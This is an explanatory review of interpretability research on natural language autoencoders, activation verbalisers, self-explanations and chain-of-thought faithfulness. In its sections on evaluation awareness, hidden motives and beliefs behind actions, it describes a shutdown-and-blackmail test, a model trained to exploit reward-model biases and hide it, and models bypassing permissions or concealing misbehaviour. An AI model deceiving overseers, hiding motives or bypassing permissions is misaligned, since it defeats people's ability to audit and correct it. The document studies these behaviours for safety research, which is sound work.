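The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's average loss to the average loss from always guessing the mean activation. If the autoencoder's loss is 0.15 and guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.50, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

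An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when an activation replaces a word in its input, so training begins with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

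The main stage repeats one cycle many times. The verbaliser writes explanations of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that give a small loss. At the same time, a small change to the reconstructor's weights reduces its errors on those explanations. For three Claude models, the fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8.

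The loss rewards recovery of the activation and doesn't require the sentences to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The supervised start and a penalty for drifting too far from the style learned there prevent this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for a hidden code by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, though what the words say may still be false.

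### Editing an explanation

An experimenter can test an explanation by changing it and observing what the target does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

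Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation).

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the target's activation at the line break. At high enough strengths, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activation that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because pushing the activation towards "mouse" might change the ending whatever the activation originally contained. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text is closer to an interchange intervention. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in a smaller model,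 Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyming plan.

In a second experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations, replacing only "reward" with "penalty". Steering the model with the difference between the original and edited versions produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked simply by promoting the word "odd". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before choosing a number.

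Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker interpretation, in which the added direction may act like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The model would respond to it whether the original state was a belief, a record of its instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment still shows that changing this state affects the model's choice, at least in this setting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and that they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

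### False details on the right theme

Verbalisers confabulate, meaning they make fluent but false claims about the input or the model. One explanation in the rhyming experiment attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a real collection of such records, which fitted the subject but was never mentioned in the passage.

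This pattern is common. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), a language model checked the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims against the input text. It judged 64% of claims about themes to be true, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Readers can therefore put more trust in a claim that the text is about Korean history than in the name of a king.

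Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. They ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's explanation had appeared in the earlier ones. This is probably because neighbouring activations carry much of the same information about the text, while the details the verbaliser makes up change from one explanation to the next. But any fixed bias in the verbaliser will also recur, since it writes all the explanations. Broad claims are also more likely both to recur and to be true, which may explain part of the pattern.

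The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from an explanation made reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one. That difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld explain the flat rate by distinguishing between identifying a state and describing it. In their hypothetical example, an explanation links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, just as a shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents. A false account of the model's purpose would then not harm reconstruction, as long as it didn't change the rebuilt activation much.

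Zhang and Turner tested how far this can go by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one run, they had Claude write deliberately false descriptions for the supervised stage. For example, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft in an advertisement came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. By the end of training, this autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally, although Claude judged 99.3% of the claims in its descriptions implausible. The scores may be close partly because even the false descriptions almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the reconstruction depends on that word.

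In another run, the researchers ended every description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. It was the same for every activation, so it did not help the reconstructor. Training therefore favours wording that varies with the activation, which is what Helmholtz required of a sign. A false claim can meet that requirement if different texts reliably produce different falsehoods.

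The developer Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar autoencoder and saw the same problem. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his autoencoder's explanations were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. He took the 95.7% figure mainly as confirmation that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

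In small open models, training can make confabulation worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained autoencoders for three such models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. The input text did not support, or contradicted, more than 75% of the claims in explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. This figure may overstate the errors, because a correct claim about what the model is about to write could lack support in the text before it. The explanations were still informative, since a language model given only the explanations could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

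### Measuring whether a model thinks it is being tested

A model may behave differently in a safety test if it recognises that it is being tested. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but they might also represent this without writing it. Researchers call this unverbalised evaluation awareness. Nobody can observe such a state directly, so a measure of it needs evidence of construct validity.

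In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test. But an explanation of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To turn such passages into a measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser explain the activation at each one. A language model then graded every explanation, and a transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 expressed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This supports the grading but is not evidence that the explanations are true. A second grader recorded whether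 the model itself had written about being tested.

The researchers then made three changes that should have affected how strongly the model believed it was in a test.

| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts instead of real use | Increase | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | Increase or decrease | As expected on all six evaluations |
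| More realistic prompts | Decrease | Lower or equal on all 11 evaluations, with several differences small enough to be chance |

On 7 of the 10 evaluations where measured awareness exceeded 5%, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports measured awareness of 16% on a test for destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The 5% threshold is less reliable than these contrasts, because two positives in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%. An evaluation just above 5% may therefore not differ from real coding work.

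For the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those from a matched prompt, and added it at every layer. This is weaker evidence than the other two comparisons because the verbaliser reads the same activations that the researchers changed, so it could have detected the added signal even if the model didn't use it. On three evaluations, however, steering away from awareness also made the model itself write less about being tested, so the steering direction does influence the model's output.

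For the third comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts to resemble real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was.

All three results are consistent with the hypothesis that the explanations track the model's belief. But Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way. The results therefore do not rule out the most obvious alternatives. The grading examples support this objection. One explanation that counted as aware described the model as thinking through a question in the style of GPQA, a well-known science benchmark. A model could recognise that style while believing that it was helping a student to revise. Both positive transcripts from real coding work were conversations about designing evaluations,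 so the measure also seems to respond to evaluation as a topic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did address one such alternative. They included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards, because these resemble safety tests in content. Measured awareness was low in these conversations too. To separate belief from format, they could use real requests that look like exam questions, and tests that look natural but that the model can recognise for some other reason.

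The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which the model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, yet measured awareness was lower than written awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since 50 sampled tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But they also found that even the explanations of tokens right next to the remark did not express awareness. Sampling cannot explain that, so the verbaliser can evidently miss awareness that the model puts into words.

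They conclude that the measure is directional and not calibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The score depends partly on how many tokens are explained per transcript, because one positive grade is enough for a transcript to count as aware. If each explanation independently had a 1% chance of a positive grade, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens each, compared with about 10% with 10 tokens each.

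### Searching for a hidden motive

In an auditing experiment, researchers plant a motive in a model, so they have a known answer to check an interpretation against. The target here was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

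Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate the target and find the common cause of its odd behaviour. The agent succeeded if it established that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, and noticing chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Depending on the run, the agent could use the natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, a search of the training data, or a combination of these.

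Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent prompted the target to show one of its quirks and found an explanation that linked the quirk to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. It did not reliably help in any condition.

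Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without the natural language autoencoder and gained nothing from it. It also did not help them find significantly more quirks. The explanations varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

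The comparison with the sparse autoencoder was also uneven. The researchers trained both tools on general text that did not include the invented documents, but the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the target, which had already been trained on them. Given an activation about chocolate, the verbaliser might therefore have produced the reference to the Oxford study from its own weights. That would not matter to an auditor who only wants to find out what the target has learned. But it would mean that the natural language autoencoder's better result does not show that the target was representing reward models when it added the chocolate.

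### Whose knowledge the sentences contain

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues raised this problem for earlier verbalisers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. A verbaliser that only restates the input, or answers from its own knowledge, conveys no privileged information.

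One common test includes questions such as what currency a country uses. A verbaliser trained by Pan's method answered 64% of the questions correctly when given activations from Llama, an open model. The same language model also answered 64% correctly when given only the original text. For a second model, Ministral, the score was 61% with activations and 68% with the text alone. Success on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything about the target beyond the target's input.

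Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the input text from a layer's activations. A language model that answered the questions from the recovered text did about as well as the verbaliser on most tasks. A verbaliser could succeed in the same way, by working out what the target model had read and then answering as any language model would.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, researchers taught the target model facts about imaginary people and asked the verbaliser about them. When the people's attributes were also invented, the verbalisers never answered correctly. The researchers then taught the facts to the verbaliser instead of the target. A verbaliser that read only the target's activations should have scored no better than chance. But one named people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time, with at most ten foods to choose from, so it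 must have been using its own knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues responded with a similar test of activation oracles. They trained target models on facts about 100 imaginary people whose attributes could not be guessed from their names. The input was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had never received activations from these retrained targets. Accuracy on open-ended questions was about 5% for an untrained verbaliser, about 14% for oracles of open models, and 35% with Haiku 3.5. The oracles were still usually wrong, but their extra correct answers could not have come from the input text or from facts the oracles had learned themselves.

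Results on secret words support the same reply. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to hide a secret word. Each trained model read the same text as the original, so the subtraction should remove much of what the input contributes. The autoencoder recovered the secret word from the difference for most of the trained models.

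Further evidence comes from a real problem at Anthropic, where an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, often before anything in the message could have suggested it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the training data, which independently confirmed a hypothesis that the text alone had not suggested.

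These successes show that verbalisers can convey privileged information, but not that any particular sentence does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on most of their general evaluations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may be recovering the input text. It suggests using better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text that the target has written.

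Lek and colleagues tried changing the reward. The usual loss can fail to reward an explanation that is true and informative. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two point in opposite directions. For any guess u of length 1, their squared errors are 2 − 2u₁ and 2 + 2u₁, where u₁ is the horizontal component of u. These average 2, the same as with no explanation.

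Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the activation is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right". With this reward, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, another open model. The explanations remained about as informative. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues caution that the new reward does not guarantee a faithful account of the model's mechanism.

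In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) proposes training the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. He tests each decoded claim by reversing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. A false claim can still produce a large effect if the reconstructor depends on its wording, so checking the claim also requires a separate probe or an intervention on the target.

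## Judging an explanation by the behaviour it predicts

Under counterfactual simulatability, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on changed inputs. Checking an explanation this way takes less effort than using a separate probe or an intervention. Researchers can apply it to any explanation in words, whether it came from a verbaliser, an attribution method or the model itself, without decoding any internal state.

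### Predictions with and without the explanation

Suppose the route-planning assistant sends a lorry along the longer road and explains that the bridge has a weight limit. Researchers ask an observer to predict its route for a small car on the same journey. An observer who accepts the explanation will predict that the car goes over the bridge. The researchers then run the assistant with the car in place of the lorry and check the prediction.

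In a full experiment they do this for many pairs of original and changed inputs. The observer sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the changed input, and predicts the new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide it by the largest gain possible:

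normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is nine percentage points. They were wrong 30% of the time without explanations, so the explanations remove 9/30 = 30% of their errors. The table compares this case with two others.

| Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | Share of errors removed |
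|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 9 points | 30% |
| 79% | 79% | 0 points | 0% |
| 90% | 93% | 3 points | 30% |

The explanations in the first two rows lead to the same accuracy, but those in the second row are useless because observers did just as well without them. An earlier version of the measure, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, recorded only the accuracy with explanations, so both would have scored the same. If observers are already right 98% of the time without explanations, they can gain at most two percentage points, so a chance difference of one point changes the normalised score by half its maximum.

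The result also depends on how researchers change the inputs. If the changes rarely alter the model's answer, an observer can do well by repeating the original answer. If the changes are too large, even a correct explanation may not help. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram, so the hummingbird is heavier. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also needs to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, and the explanation doesn't include it.

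An explanation can also leak the answer. If the assistant adds that it would send a small car over the bridge, the observer can copy this prediction without learning anything about the assistant's reasons. Leakage would be worse if observers had to predict the original answer, because explanations usually restate it. Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a leakage-adjusted version of simulatability in 2020. A simple check is to show observers only the explanation and count separately the cases in which it is enough for them to predict the answer.

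### What models' own explanations add

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested whether these explanations were consistent with the model's behaviour, and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The paper warned that there was no reason to trust free-form explanations, which its checks could not test. Researchers can, however, test free-form explanations using simulatability.

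Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee was likely to leave, or whether a car should swerve when people would die either way. To keep the changes realistic, each changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. They used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, and five other language models served as observers.

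Explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, removing between 11% and 36.5% of the observers' errors. The share of errors removed also varied by subject, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on predicting diabetes. Some combinations of model and dataset showed no clear gain.

Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both cases, and Mayne and colleagues note that the explanations never mentioned gender. This was not typical of the failures they examined. When the task was to predict income, for example,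 explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did.

Any sensible discussion of a case might help observers predict a model's behaviour, so a gain does not show that an explanation describes that particular model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of errors, and the substitutes removed 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the researchers interpret as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. However, the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what observers learned from an explanation was not specific to the model that wrote it. The researchers also acknowledge that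 a model might have learned general facts about itself during training rather than examined how it made a decision.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness often treat a single run as definitive, although a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have removed 78% of errors, whereas explanations removed 36%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

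### People as observers, and attributions in words

People gained less than the model observers did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw GPT-4's explanations of its original answers. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain small enough to be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

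Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question, but they could also distract. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used it to infer how the model would judge police officers. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but does not determine the next answer.

When language models replaced the volunteers as observers, explanations helped a weaker model gain about 30 points on average and a stronger one about 15. The stronger model gained less because it predicted better without explanations. On the questions the volunteers had answered, they and a model observer made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with model observers is therefore poor evidence that a person would benefit.

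Researchers can also use simulatability to compare very different kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) put feature attributions into words and compared them with models' own explanations. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

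| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Sentence with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| That sentence and its highest-scoring words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Highest-scoring words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 points |
| Highest-scoring evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
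| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 points |

Fluent wording did not make an attribution more useful, and isolated words did not help at all. Step-by-step reasoning was by far the most useful, but much of it was about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers, and still by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers.

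Leakage may also have contributed. In one successful case, the changed question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning behind the original answer included the remark that the passage did not mention that office. An observer who read this needed to know almost nothing about the model to predict that it would decline to answer.

### Written reasoning that omits a cause

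The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is also an interpretation of the model, and a natural place to look for the causes of the answer. To test whether the causes appear there, researchers add a hint to the question that could influence the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, they count its reasoning as unfaithful. Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised this test in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it on newer models in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

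METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replied in August 2025 that written reasoning can be informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense. The hint test detects one omission, and the rest of the reasoning may still be accurate and useful. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions about their 18 models when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

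The hint test has also become less useful, because it yields evidence only when a hint changes the answer. If hints change 400 of 1,000 answers, researchers can check whether 400 explanations omit the hint, but if hints change only four, researchers learn very little. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the hints reliably, and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

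Results on planted hints may not carry over to ordinary causes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. The paper also presents omissions that occurred without any planted hint, found using CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for unexpected behaviour and edits prompts to find its causes.

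In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning included the claim that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

In another case, a user asked for an alternative history and described Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator". The model portrayed him as a peacemaker in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning didn't mention how it would portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the number of responses that portrayed the character as a peacemaker to 3, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request.

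Even so, an AI observer predicted the effects of edits better when transcripts included written reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.81 without it. The two scores come from different sets of behaviours, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits METR's point that incomplete reasoning can still help a reader. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, or a show's place on a list, a reader cannot conclude that it had no influence on the answer.

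### Testing interpretability tools on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE mainly to find out whether tools that read activations help explain behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. An AI agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, runs the model another 30 times after each edit, and writes an explanation. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

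In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to describe code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range, for example 2 to 9 for randomNum(10, 2), which returns 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effect of each edit, not the agent's explanations, since the agent may have missed important causes. An observer receives the transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out edits with effects in between. The false claims are not obviously wrong,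 because the agent had considered those edits worth trying.

The main observer was Claude Opus 4.8. In some runs it could make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The oracle answered a question about a stretch of the transcript in each call, and the other two described the activations at up to 32 tokens. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

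| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied the number of calls from two to ten. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool, but it found none.

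The tools did affect the observers' judgements. With the natural language autoencoder, the main observer reversed 16% of its judgements on true claims and 10% on false ones, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. These reversals lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

A plausible description can mislead. In one example, Gemma had to call a tool about a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of another tool. The autoencoder's descriptions of those tokens concerned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The observer concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. The observer had leaned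 towards the right answer before consulting the autoencoder.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lack of any gain to the descriptions not stating that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both, but an observer could already see both in the transcript. An AI judge found an explicit causal statement in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the observer's prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

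This helps reconcile the result with the tools' success at finding secret words and hidden motives in specially trained models. In those models, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. With CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes. The experiment doesn't settle whether the information needed to identify the cause is absent from activations and recoverable only from the model's weights or circuits, or present in a form that current tools do not reveal.

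Models' own explanations did not help observers predict the models' behaviour in this setting either, whether they came from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The earlier study of 18 models may have had a different result because its models explained classifications from a short list of features, while the Qwen models explained mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on CHIVE's explanations, their new explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones with specific, confident errors.

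Training the models to answer yes or no about individual edits worked better. Both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the transcript, and both improved on hint experiments they had not been trained on. To test whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves, the researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Any advantage a model has in explaining itself therefore seems small or limited to certain tasks.

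### How far the result extends

Anyone who can run the model can make an edit and see what it does, so nobody needs a tool to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues treat this task as a proxy for questions with no checkable answer, such as whether a model's unspoken belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour. They acknowledge in their summary that most CHIVE behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a more distinct internal state, which a tool could read more easily. The researchers also do not know how well any observer could have predicted the effects, since some may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

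The test concerns choosing between proposed causes, but supporters of these tools often value them for suggesting causes. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this benefit too, at least when someone wants to explain a particular behaviour. They described four cases from the original work on natural language autoencoders to two older Claude models, without revealing the causes. One was the model that answered English messages in Russian. For every case, each model had the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This weakens the claim that researchers needed the autoencoder to think of these causes. But Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and someone would still have to work out which of the three guesses was right.

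### Beliefs that imply a prediction

A test like this can arguably also be applied to claims about what a model believed. Anthropic uses interpretability tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, to make claims such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim describes a state rather than what would have happened under other conditions, but Karvonen and colleagues argue that it is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate.

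An explanation that a model thought its action was allowed is reassuring only if the model rarely takes that action once it is clearly forbidden. Suppose two models each bypass a permission check in 40% of runs, and a verbaliser describes both as viewing the bypass as legitimate. When researchers add a sentence to the prompt that clearly forbids the bypass, the first model's rate falls to 2% and the second's only to 39%. The description might have been true of both models, but it is a good excuse only for the first.

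The second model's result has two possible explanations. Its view of the bypass may not have influenced what it did, or it may have still viewed the bypass as legitimate because it thought the new rule did not apply. To tell which is right, the researchers would have to read the model's internal state again after the edit. The first model's result is also inconclusive, because the new sentence drew attention to the permission check as well as forbidding the bypass. A control sentence that mentioned the check without forbidding the bypass would show whether drawing attention to the check was enough to produce the result. Difficulties like these are why Karvonen and colleagues warn that clean experiments on such beliefs are hard to design.

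It also matters when researchers read the model's internal state. If they read the activations after the bypass, they may find a judgement about what the model has just done rather than one that led to the bypass. Similarly, a model can represent that it has deceived someone even if it didn't intend to.

A worrying claim depends less on what the model would otherwise have done. Another example is the claim that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Developers would have reason to investigate a model that recognises concealment and carries on, even if it would have written the same code without knowing this. Karvonen and colleagues accept that detecting such states can be valuable in itself, but they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive until an experiment supports them. They also recommend reporting separately what a reader could have learned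 from the transcript alone.

### Where predictions and internal states disagree

An explanation can get a perfect simulatability score and still be false. Suppose an observer sees one of the parity machines answer "no" to 110 and has to predict its answers to other strings. Without an explanation, the observer is right half the time. With the explanation "it keeps a count of the ones and reports whether the total is odd", the observer is always right, so the normalised gain is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Mayne and colleagues would call this explanation perfectly faithful, even though it is true only of the counting machine. Block's conversation machine raises the same problem for beliefs, because an observer who believed it held Aunt Bertha's opinions would predict its replies well.

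*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's explanation with its hidden states. It extracts the concepts that the explanation presents as important, then uses an interpretability method to test for each one inside the model. The score is the share of these concepts that the method finds.

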